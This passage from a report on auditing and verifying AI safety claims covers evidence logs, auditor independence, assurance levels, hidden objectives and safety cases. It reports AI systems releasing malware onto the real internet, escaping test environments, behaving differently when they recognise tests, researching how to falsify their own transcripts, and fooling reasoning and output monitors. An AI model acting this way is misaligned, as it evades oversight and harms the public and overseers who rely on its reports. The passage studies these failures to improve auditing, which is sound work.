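Models that recognise tests cause a further problem, since they may behave differently under test than in use. Anthropic's follow-up found something close to the reverse of the usual worry, which is that a model will behave better when it suspects a test. Anthropic built a simulation based on one of the incidents it had disclosed in July, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had released malicious software on the real internet while insisting in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. In the simulation, Mythos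 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the results apply to real systems. The drop from 80% to 30% is reasonable evidence that the newer models are less reckless in this scenario, but the 30% figure can't be used as p in the formula for any real deployment.

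### Evidence that software writes

Evidence that a control ran throughout a period mostly comes from records that software makes while running. OSCAL, a NIST format, lets organisations describe controls and assessment results in machine-readable files. In the assessment results file, an observation records what someone measured, a finding records whether the system satisfied the control, and a risk records what a failure might lead to. A separate file tracks repairs.

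Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, extended OSCAL with 16 properties for AI, such as a test's threshold and the reason for choosing it. They also wrote software that checks the controls during model training, and tested it on a credit-scoring model with a public dataset of 1,000 people. One control compared outcomes between age groups and required a ratio above 0.50. The software measured 0.286, marked the control "not satisfied", recorded a risk and opened a repair item. It can also fingerprint the data and list the software versions. An auditor with these records can recompute the result instead of relying on a reported figure.

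The files are only as good as the measurements and choices that go into them. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues report a ratio of 0.818 for a comparison between men and women, which passes the threshold of 0.80, but the rates they later give for the two groups have a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The two figures may measure different things, though the paper doesn't explain the difference. A program that checks the file's format would accept either. The threshold for age was also much looser than the one for sex. The format has a field for justifying a threshold, but someone has to judge whether the justification is sound. Auditors should also check the enforcement setting, since the same control can halt training, send a warning or merely write to a log. The work covers training and validation, not operation after release, and its lead author works for the company whose tool it describes.

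*AIREP*, the protocol for recording individual decisions, covers the period after release. It has four types of record because people often treat evidence of one event as evidence of the next. The examples use the shop's gate.

| Record | What it reports | Shop example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | What the system decided about a request | The gate decides to block a price change | Whether the gate told the catalogue |
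| Control | That one side sent an instruction, or that the other received it | The gate reports sending "block"; the catalogue reports receiving it | Whether the catalogue obeyed |
| Execution | That an action happened, failed or did not go ahead | The catalogue reports that it held the change back | Whether the price stayed the same |
| Effect | The state of things afterwards | A separate script reads the price and finds it unchanged | Whether blocking the change was the right decision |

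A control record can include a fingerprint of the authorised action, and an execution record can include a fingerprint of the action that took place. If the shop authorised a price of €20 and the catalogue set €2, the fingerprints will differ. AIREP's checking software also distinguishes "missing" from "failure". If the gate sent an instruction and nobody recorded receiving it, the software treats the receipt as missing and does not assume that the instruction arrived or that it got lost. The software can report that the records cover every required system only if someone supplies a list of those systems. Anthropic's first review had the same weakness, because it searched only the transcripts Anthropic knew might matter, and its list of them was short.

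The holder of a signing key can sign a false record, so a valid signature does not make a record true. AIREP remains an experimental protocol by a single author, and its trial against an outside agent system used 11 invented scenarios. Hillier, whose own scheme for labelling evidence also dates from 2026, wrote an independent checker for AIREP records, and its results matched the expected ones in 17 of 18 cases. AIREP's developer attributes the exception to a mistake in the expected result. Hillier had the expected results in advance, so the test was not blind.

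The July agents show why it matters who can write to a record. They researched ways to falsify their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read them. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated were false in places, though every instance it saw was small. Under AIREP, whoever produces a control record declares whether the controlled system can write to the authority behind the instruction, but AIREP does not verify the declaration.

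A model can mislead its overseers without altering any log. In July, Anthropic explained its incidents partly by what the models believed. In September it withdrew that explanation as too strong, because it was based only on what the models wrote. Anthropic also tested its monitors against the three July incidents. Newly installed monitors that can block actions in real time caught these behaviours reliably. But monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless. A network log of the same run would have shown connections to the real internet, regardless of what the model wrote.

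## Checking claims said to be independently verified

The shop's register has "None" under independent verification. Suppose the shop hires a consultancy to check its pricing agent and changes the entry to "Verified by an outside firm". A customer still can't tell how much to believe the entry without knowing who paid the firm, what it could see, which claim and version it tested, whether it could publish the result, and whether its tests would have exposed an unauthorised price change.

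### Questions to ask about an outside check

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose rules for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They do not count a company's internal audit team as independent, even if it works separately from the people who build the products. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company they audit, and their pay should not depend on what they find. Even with a fixed fee, an auditor may expect to lose next year's contract if it reports problems. Other fields therefore treat an auditor as dependent once one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. That limit may be hard to meet with so few frontier AI companies to audit, so Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that don't rely on the audited company.

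An outside firm with "black-box" access can send a model inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer does. "Grey-box" access also shows some of the model's internals, and "white-box" access includes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Auditors also need things no customer sees, such as versions with the safeguards removed, incident reports and staff to interview. Companies have good reason to be careful, since leaked weights could let others run the model without its safeguards. Auditors can work on the company's premises, or on special hardware that keeps each side's secrets from the other. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried such hardware with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in production. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial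 auditors do.

An audit's findings can also be correct for the systems it examined but wrong for the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens. The auditors may examine the best-behaved of a company's many systems, or the company may change the settings afterwards. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, or the public product may be secure while the servers that store the weights are not. An audit of OpenAI's public products in early July 2026, however thorough, would have missed the test environment from which agents were about to reach Hugging Face.

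Evaluators' freedom to publish matters because a company could otherwise commission several checks and release only the favorable ones. Suppose a claim is false and each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing the fault. If the company hires five evaluators who work separately, it has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of getting at least one clean report to publish. At present, evaluators usually work under confidential, individually negotiated contracts, and companies can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Letting a company redact trade secrets does much less harm than letting it withhold the whole report.

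An auditor can plant faults to test whether a check could have found the claim false. The shop might add ten unauthorised changes to a copy of September's records without telling the firm where they are. The firm's clean report on the real records is good evidence if the firm finds nine of the changes, but very weak evidence if it finds two. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors register their questions, measurements and pass marks before they see any results.

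A more useful entry for the shop would be: "The shop paid the firm, which examined only release 4.2 over two weeks in October 2026. The firm had full access to the gate code and price history, found nine of ten planted changes, and was free to publish."

### Common Criteria levels

In a Common Criteria evaluation, the vendor states its security claims in a document called a Security Target, which also describes the product and the threats it faces. An accredited commercial laboratory checks these claims. The vendor pays for the evaluation, so the laboratory may have a conflict of interest, but a national body decides whether to issue a certificate.

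The evaluation follows one of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 15408-5:2023*, the European edition of the part of the standard that defines them, names the lowest level "Functionally tested" and the highest "Formally verified design and tested".

| Level | What the level involves | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | The laboratory tests the product against a specification and reads the user guidance; the vendor need not help | Products facing no serious threats |
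| EAL2 | The vendor also hands over design information and its own test results | Older systems without complete development records |
| EAL3 | The laboratory thoroughly investigates the product and how the vendor developed it | Products whose vendor followed sound practice from the design stage |
| EAL4 | The vendor uses rigorous commercial methods; usually the highest level that is affordable for an existing product | General-purpose operating systems, including several versions of Windows |
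| EAL5 | The vendor plans for the level from the start and uses some specialist security engineering | Smart cards |
| EAL6 | The vendor applies specialist security engineering throughout a rigorous development process | Products protecting high-value assets |
| EAL7 | The vendor supports the design with extensive formal analysis | Small products with a narrow security function |

A product can have a high evaluation assurance level (EAL) and do little for a particular buyer. Suppose a device that lets data flow in only one direction has EAL7, and a file server has EAL4. The evaluators examined the device much more deeply, but it is no use to a buyer who needs to control which employees can open which files. The level shows how closely evaluators checked the claims the vendor chose to make in the Security Target. SIST (2026), Slovenia's standards body, likewise describes the levels in the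 latest edition as increasing in rigour of evaluation. There is little or no published evidence that products at higher levels also provide their security functions more reliably, though this is plausible and many buyers assume it.

A certificate applies to a particular version of a product, and later versions sometimes receive lower ratings. Version 4.1 of VMware's ESXi, software for running several virtual computers on one machine, reached EAL4 with extra requirements. A later VMware release, vSphere 5.5 Update 2, received EAL2 in 2015, also with extra requirements. VMware may have chosen a cheaper evaluation, so the lower rating does not necessarily mean that the later product was worse. In the 1990s, vendors reported spending between $1 million and $2.5 million on evaluations comparable to EAL4.

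### Aviation's independence requirements

DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, requires more independent checking when a failure would be more dangerous, and it specifies how much more. Holloway notes in the NASA paper *Making the Implicit Explicit* that compliance with the previous edition was the main route to approval for software on commercial aircraft for about two decades. The applicant first works out the worst effect of a software failure. That effect determines the software's level, which sets how many objectives the applicant has to meet and how many of them require independence.

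| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries among passengers | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: a slightly smaller margin or a change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
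| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The number of objectives rises by only 15% from level C to level A, but the number requiring independence rises sixfold. So for the most dangerous software, the standard mainly adds the requirement that more of the work be checked by people who didn't do it.

In DO-178C, independence means that the person who verifies an item is not the person who wrote it, and that the project documents this separation. The verifier can be a close colleague of the writer, whereas independent verification requires someone outside the builder's organisation. Certification authorities provide an outside check by reviewing the project at set stages. An AI company that reports "independent review in line with aviation practice" might therefore mean only that its engineers checked each other's work.

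The severity rating determines how much independent checking is required, so a rating that is too mild reduces that checking. Boeing's mild rating for an unwanted MCAS activation made it acceptable to rely on a single sensor. AI companies that rate the severity of their own risks have an incentive to rate them low.

Meeting every objective also does not show that particular software is safe. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* contrasts safety cases with standards, which generally prescribe development processes, tests and documents. The argument that these activities make an aircraft safe is largely unstated in a standard, and Holloway's paper is a step towards writing it down for DO-178C. Aviation can rely on an unstated argument more safely than AI can, because it has decades of flights by which to judge the result.

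### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI companies. A level describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusion, so an auditor could in principle report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | What the auditors can see | How far they rely on the company's word | What they could still miss |
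|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system from the outside, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Largely at face value | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internals of the main systems; samples of logs; records of decisions; staff from several departments | As a guide to where to look, with conclusions based mainly on direct evidence | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
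| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Very little, because auditors check every important part of the company's safety case directly | Deception that corrupts the monitoring; tampered hardware from a supplier |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware samples; staff and sites at short notice | Not at all, because auditors assume the company may be trying to cheat | Evasion methods nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

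Taking a company's word is risky even when the company is honest. In July 2026, neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test environments had an open internet connection, so an AAL-1 auditor who asked about it would probably have received a sincere but false answer. At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests and compare what staff do with what policy requires. They also compare statistical patterns in the outputs to check that the model they tested is the one customers use.

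AAL-3 adds compute accounting, which tracks how a company used its computing power. Suppose a company's chips could have run for 100 million hours in a year, and auditors can match 97 million hours to known work or idle time. Any secret training run then has to fit into the other 3 million. If training a dangerous model would take 20 million, the auditors can rule out a secret run of that size, provided they know about all the company's chips. AAL-4 is meant to deal with hidden chips too, through unannounced inspections and rewards for employees who report them.

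Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, and acknowledge that some other professions would not call such a limited check an audit. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible for now, but think that with early investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the upper levels.

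The levels are a proposal with no legal force, and the upper half describes audits that nobody can yet carry out. Some of the authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they might benefit from more auditing. Readers may also mistake "Audited at AAL-2" for a safety grade, much as buyers misread Common Criteria levels. They still need to know the audit's scope and findings.

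### What developers use outside assessors for

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three purposes for which the Forum's members, which develop frontier models, use outside assessors: confirming the developer's work, testing its robustness with different methods, and supplementing the developer's expertise. A company could truthfully write "a third party assessed our model" after any of these assessments, but they support its claims to very different degrees.

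Confirmation can mean rerunning the developer's tests, reviewing how the developer designed them, or following the reasoning from the results to the decision to release. Only rerunning the tests involves running the model. The Forum acknowledges that a review of test design can't catch mistakes that appear only when the test runs, and that a review of the reasoning relies on documents that describe how a system should work. An assessor who did only those two reviews has not checked how the model behaves.

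Assessors who test robustness choose their own methods, and may try to break the safeguards as an attacker would. This comes closest to independent verification, because the assessors aren't limited to the failures the developer thought of. But the Forum allows the developer's own staff to do some of this work if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests. Brundage and colleagues would not accept that as third-party assurance.

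Supplementation means helping the developer rather than checking its claims. The Forum describes this work as less about evaluating safety claims. A biosecurity expert, for example, might help by designing a test that the developer's staff couldn't have written. If the same expert later reviews the test, the review isn't independent, because the expert is judging their own work.

The sharpest disagreement is about how much access assessors should get. The Forum wants them to receive only the minimum information necessary, while Brundage and colleagues want access deep enough to satisfy the auditors and the people who rely on them. Both accept that secrets need protection, so the practical question is who decides what is necessary. If the company decides, it can withhold the one document that would show the claim is false, perhaps without realising what the document shows. Brundage and colleagues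 would send such disputes to independent mediators, which seems better as long as the mediators can work quickly enough for a product release.

### Whether tests can rule out a hidden objective

More access does not help if no test could reveal the answer. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural testing cannot show that a model has no hidden objectives, because a model that conceals one produces the same test results as a model without one. They consider behavioural tests adequate for simpler claims, such as those about whether a model has a certain ability or treats two groups of people differently.

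The argument is strictly right only for a model that conceals its objective perfectly. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. Suppose also that a model with one would get through the tests undetected half the time, and that a model without one would always pass. After a clean result, the probability of a hidden objective is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 5.3%

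The tests have roughly halved the risk, from 10% to 5.3%. If the model would escape detection 99% of the time, the probability falls only to 9.9%, and if it would always escape, it stays at 10%. How much a clean result lowers the risk therefore depends on the tests' chance of catching a model that hides something, which may be low if the model can recognise tests. Even 5.3% would be far too high to call the claim verified if the possible harm is catastrophic.

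Researchers can plant faults to estimate how likely an audit is to detect a false claim. Seth and Sankarapu cite a blind exercise in which some teams tried to uncover an objective that others had hidden in a model. Teams with tools for inspecting the model's internals did much better than a team that had no access to the data. The comparison doesn't separate the value of the tools from the value of the data. Planting faults is still a good way to test an audit, though a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training.

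Seth and Sankarapu define an "audit gap" for each law or policy. They rank access on a five-step scale: behavioural testing, documents, grey-box access, white-box access, and access embedded in the state. For each instrument, they judge how much access its required evidence presupposes and how much independent evaluators routinely get. The gap is the number of steps by which the second falls below the first. For example, if a law presupposes grey-box evidence and evaluators can only test behaviour, the gap is two steps. They checked only four of the 21 instruments in their inventory against the primary legal text, and they acknowledge that their rating of evaluators' access is partly a judgement about what evaluators ought to be able to obtain.

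The scale measures an auditor's access, but the argument about hidden objectives concerns what the auditor can infer. An auditor with a full copy of the weights would have closed the gap but might still be unable to identify the model's objectives, because nobody can yet read them reliably from weights. Seth and Sankarapu accept that the science of model internals is too immature to settle the question alone. The audit gap is therefore a useful measure of one obstacle to verifying the claim, but closing it would not be enough.

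Seth and Sankarapu address the objection that careful tests within a safety case give probabilities good enough for decisions, as in aviation. They reply that aircraft fail in comparatively well-understood ways within limits set by physics, and that AI has no such limits yet. This answers the comparison with aviation, but not the general point that imperfect evidence can still shift a decision, as the 5.3% figure shows.

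They think the strongest objection is that evidence from a model's internals could be just as fragile as behavioural evidence. In one set of realistic scenarios, linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only 1 response in 10,000 is deceptive, such a probe will raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. A developer could also train a model so that the probe classifies its deceptive responses as honest.

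Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial that combines three kinds of evidence: a probe, an experiment that switches off parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. Someone other than the developer would set the pass marks, and the verifier would publish the result even if the check failed. Seth and Sankarapu think some of this evidence can be collected for models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but the full set can't yet be collected for the largest models. The trial would cover only claims that an evaluator can test on examples the developer hasn't seen, such as "the model refuses detailed help with making biological weapons". It would improve the evidence for such claims, but it would not cover a claim like "this model has no hidden objectives".

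For an auditor, the most useful reply is to change the claim being checked. In an approach called AI control, developers design safeguards meant to limit harm even if the model has bad objectives. Testers can directly try to disprove a claim such as "Whatever the model is trying to do, it cannot get data out of the test environment." Seth and Sankarapu reply that control complements evidence about the model but can't replace it, since laws often require evidence about the model itself. They have a point about the laws, and control can fail, as it did in July 2026. But investigators could establish that it had failed, whereas a hidden objective might leave no evidence.

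Seth and Sankarapu list findings that would change their minds. One would be that evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release using behavioural tests alone. Researchers could begin to measure this now with planted objectives.

### Whether another team could repeat the check

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true.

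*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. NeurIPS is a leading machine learning conference. An ordinary paper on image recognition usually comes with its code, model and a fixed set of test images. But if a developer claims that its model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, a second team can't check this without the prompts, the model version and the rules for what counts as a refusal. Developers often withhold the prompts and the instructions they gave the raters. AI companies scored an average of 40 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much they disclose.

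Some of this secrecy is justified, because a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore want authors to list every safety claim in a paper and assign each to one of three tiers. Under public disclosure, anyone can rerun the test. Under controlled disclosure, a confidential panel or approved auditors see the sensitive material and the public gets a summary, much as Anthropic has promised to give outside reviewers private versions of its risk reports. If even confidential review is impossible, the claim is restricted, and authors may mention it as context but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or safe to release.

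The restricted tier is the best idea in the proposal because it penalizes secrecy. At present, a company that says "our confidential tests found no danger" gets much the same credit as one that let others repeat the tests. But a conference can only enforce the rule on papers submitted to it, and companies make many of their safety claims in their own reports. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that those reports cite conference research and that regulators draw on it too, so a stricter standard would spread. It may spread, but slowly, and a company could avoid the rule by publishing elsewhere.

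The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a test can be difficult because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, full replication takes time and computing power, and assessors often struggle to get a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the original procedure. It also finds that replication often exposes small but important faults, such as a score that changes when someone slightly rewords the prompt.

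Repeating a bad test will usually produce the same misleading score. Suppose a developer measures the danger of biological misuse with questions from a microbiology textbook. Another team could reproduce the score exactly without either team learning whether the model can help someone make a weapon. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research in which models gave deceptive answers that fooled every monitor the researchers tried that reads model outputs, so a second team using the same monitors would probably have confirmed the wrong result. A reader who sees "independently reproduced" should therefore ask whether the second team repeated the developer's test or devised its own.

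## Combining the evidence into a verdict

After checking each kind of support, an auditor may have a sound proof, an outdated diagram, a month of clean logs and a two-week outside test for the same claim, and must still decide whether to believe it. The quickest way would be to rank the four kinds and rate the claim by the highest-ranked kind it has.

### Whether the four kinds form a ranking

A single ladder is useful because it lets a buyer compare two products at a glance and a regulator demand a higher rung for a more dangerous system. A company that has to state one rung also can't advertise whichever of four entries looks best. Aviation already uses such a scale, the levels of DO-178C.

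The aviation levels can form a ladder because each one keeps the objectives of the level below and adds more. The four kinds of support don't nest this way, since outsiders can test the shop's gate without a proof, and a mathematician can prove a property of it without a test. A ladder with independent verification at the top would also let a company reach the top by paying a consultancy to briefly review a diagram.

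The value of a check depends on how much more likely its result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a true claim always gets a clean report. The shop's own engineers attack the gate for a month and would find a fault, if there is one, 90% of the time. Because they work for the builder, suppose also that the shop would report one bad result in five as clean. A false claim then gets a clean report 28% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), so a clean report is about 3.6 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. An outside firm publishes everything but reads only the diagram, and would find a fault 10% of the time. Its clean report is only about 1.1 times as likely if the claim is true. The internal check would be that weak only if the shop reported eight bad results in nine as clean.

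Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, made the same comparison without numbers. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers rated each body of evidence as strong, moderate or weak confirmation, as mixed or neutral, or as disconfirmation. DeepMind's tests gave moderate confirmation that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak confirmation that it lacked such stealth in deployment. The strength of confirmation therefore depends on the exact wording of the claim as well as on the evidence.

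One item of evidence can also count under several kinds. Lee and colleagues treat their own categories as overlapping lenses. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) cites the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who argue that confidence "cannot be reduced to a single attribute or measurement".

A claim register should therefore record the kind of support and its strength separately. An official who has to grade many products can still use a fixed rule to combine these records into a single grade for each. For example, a claim whose failure could kill people might need at least moderate support from both implementation and independent verification. Such a rule keeps much of the ladder's simplicity but prevents a product from earning the top grade after a glance at a diagram. Nobody appears to have tried such a rule on AI systems,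 so how well it would resist gaming is uncertain.

### Rules for combining evidence

A conclusion can't be more probable than any premise it requires, because that premise is true whenever the conclusion is. Suppose the auditor is certain of the proof about the shop's gate but only 70% confident that every path to the catalogue goes through the gate. The auditor can then be at most 70% confident that the proof covers every price change.

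Confidence in a conclusion may be much lower than confidence in any one of its premises, because doubts about different premises add up. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a claim that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days. That requires detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five and shutting the system down within one. If these steps are independent and have illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, the chance of all three is 0.43. The reasoning also depends on four further conditions, which lower the probability to 0.2. For the whole argument to reach 95%, each of the seven components needs a probability of about 99.3%, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95.

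The rule applies only when every premise is necessary. If either of two alarms is enough to stop an intruder, the pair can justify more confidence than the better alarm alone.

Pieces of evidence should be counted separately only if they could fail separately. Ten test runs with the same faulty script can all be wrong together, so they add little to one run. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, suggest combining tests of a program with analysis of its code without running it, because each method removes some worries that the other leaves. The DeepMind reviewers found the stealth tests less independent than expected from their number. If an auditor can name a likely mistake that would make both of two pieces of evidence wrong, the two should count as little more than one.

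A claim's label should change only when there is new evidence. Li uses "claim drift" for the move from a version of a claim that the evidence supports to a stronger one that it doesn't. Summarising alone can cause this, as when "no break-outs in 300 attempts" becomes "no known break-outs" and then "secure". A register can prevent drift if every change of status cites a dated piece of evidence and every change of wording opens a new row. Time without an accident counts as evidence only if somebody was looking for problems. The Nimrod aircraft's 30 years of flying reassured people who weren't looking for them. If the evidence falls short, Li's remedies include collecting more, weakening the claim or narrowing the conditions in which it applies.

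Every verdict needs an expiry condition, such as a date or a new model version, because evidence describes a system as it was when examined. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which may change without the application's owner knowing. These owners can't freeze the configuration that the auditor examined, but they can ask the supplier to announce new versions and make the verdict lapse if the supplier won't.

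DeepMind used a testing schedule instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card describes alert thresholds, which give early warning of "critical capability levels", the levels of dangerous ability that DeepMind tests for. If a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular tests won't reach the corresponding critical level. The reviewers objected that developers are trying to improve some of these abilities, because a model that understands its situation is a more useful product. They wanted the safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. That seems right, although a company can only act on such a condition if it monitors the behaviour.

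*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes how to revise confidence while a system operates. It starts from test results for a cone detector, which found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The method divides confidence into belief (0.9558), disbelief (0.0434) and uncertainty (0.0008), which are 2,334, 106 and 2 divided by their sum. The uncertainty is small because the sample is large, but an equally large sample of unrepresentative images would give the same figure. The method therefore adds uncertainty by judgement to account for the quality of the dataset, which gives evidence from operation more room to change the result.

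### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, an engineer can test "The gate may accept expired tokens while the token service restarts", but "The gate might have bugs" is too vague to investigate.

Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to safety cases, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), requires people to search for defeaters and record the response to each, to counter confirmation bias. Barrett and colleagues describe three possible outcomes. If investigators refute the defeater, the claim stands. If they sustain it, the developer has to change the system or the argument. If they can do neither, the developer may accept a residual doubt, but only after assessing the risk. Until one of these happens, the claim and every claim above it count as unsupported.

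This is strict, because one open question about a minor premise suspends the entire case. But it follows from the rule about necessary premises, and it removes the temptation to let many favourable results override a serious doubt.

A safety case may have no recorded defeaters because nobody has challenged it. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, collected counts from six published cases, which averaged 144 claims and 99 defeaters. Five of the six listed between 7 and 37 residual doubts each.

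Barrett and colleagues compare the search for defeaters to a trial, in which the prosecution's bias offsets the defence's. The team that writes the case looks for weaknesses first, followed by colleagues who had no part in writing it, and then outsiders. Barrett and colleagues cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. They suggest starting with the defeaters that are most likely to be right and easiest to investigate. They leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence or only restore it. A small increase seems reasonable, provided the investigation could have confirmed the defeater.

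The review of DeepMind's case shows how hard such cases can be to judge. DeepMind had argued that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops anyone less stealthy. The reviewers offered two counterexamples that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a bad software release sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

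The reviewers define severe harm as at least $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, a threshold that CrowdStrike meets and Knight Capital doesn't. But DeepMind has elsewhere defined severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and it is doubtful that a software outage meets that standard. The defeater clearly works against the sentence as DeepMind wrote it, but it may not work against what DeepMind meant, because the safety case didn't define "severe harm". The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or published it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment.

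### Putting numbers on confidence

Many researchers have tried to calculate how confident people should be in a safety case. A typical method assigns a probability to each piece of evidence, then combines the probabilities step by step up to the main claim. Rushby (2017) argues for trying because standards such as DO-178C allow less work for less dangerous software, so people should be able to estimate how much confidence is lost by doing less.

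Bloomfield and Rushby give examples for both sides of the dispute. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" in different ways, and a number might have prevented the confusion. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers worried about seals in cold weather, but managers relied on risk estimates that left out much of the uncertainty.

The main objection to these calculations is that there is little evidence they work. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 12 techniques for NASA. The usual evidence for a technique was one worked example with a plausible answer. They repeated the examples where they could, then changed them to look for implausible answers, which they found for nine of the techniques. They accept that an imperfect technique might still do better than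 the alternatives, but showing this would require controlled experiments or historical studies. They concluded that such techniques need further validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

The simplest methods can also give a more careful argument a lower score. One multiplies the probabilities of the premises. Another adds up the doubts (1 minus each probability) and subtracts the total from 1, which gives a lower bound on confidence even if the premises are related. Suppose one company supports its conclusion with a single broad claim at 95%, and another with ten narrow claims at 99% each. Multiplying gives the second company about 90%, below the first company's 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby, who had proposed both methods, no longer recommend them for general use, because confidence falls towards the top of any large argument almost regardless of its content.

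In their new method, the calculation depends on why a step has several premises. If the premises address the same concern in different ways, confidence can rise. If each covers a different set of circumstances, a different calculation applies. They report that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect the method. This is an improvement, but Graydon and Holloway asked for validation, which takes more than withstanding known counterexamples, and the inputs are still people's estimates.

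The work may not take long. Diemert and Weber estimate 13 to 26 hours for an argument of about 350 elements, depending on the method. Their own method is, by their estimate, the fastest of the three by a small margin. They assumed that judging each piece of evidence takes five minutes and did not time anyone. At 30 minutes each, the 13 hours would become about 68. Both figures are small next to the DeepMind review, which took six people about four person-months in total and still didn't produce a number for overall confidence.

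Numerical confidence estimates are more useful for finding weak spots than for giving a verdict. The slides *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, on software for building safety cases, apply them only to arguments that have already passed a soundness check. Assessors use them to track weak and strong parts and don't base the overall decision on them. The DeepMind reviewers similarly found it valuable to work through how strongly each piece of evidence supported a claim, but found the outputs "not directly useful". An auditor might therefore investigate the premise with the lowest estimate, without publishing "94% confident" as a verdict.

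### A worked example with two filters

In this invented example, a company runs a chatbot behind two filters. A word filter blocks requests that contain known dangerous phrases, and a classifier, a small AI model, judges whatever the word filter lets through. The company claims that in August 2026, fewer than 1% of harmful requests got through both filters of release 7.

The company had tested each filter separately on the same collection of harmful requests, and each missed 5%. These tests show only that the share of requests both filters miss is between 0%, if they never miss the same request, and 5%, if they always do. If the filters fail independently, that share is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, a quarter of what the claim allows. But the claim depends on independence, which nobody has checked, so it is unresolved.

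An auditor then compares the two filters' logs and finds that 3% of traffic skips the classifier, because an older version of the phone app connects through a different server. If harmful requests skip it at the same rate, the share that gets through is

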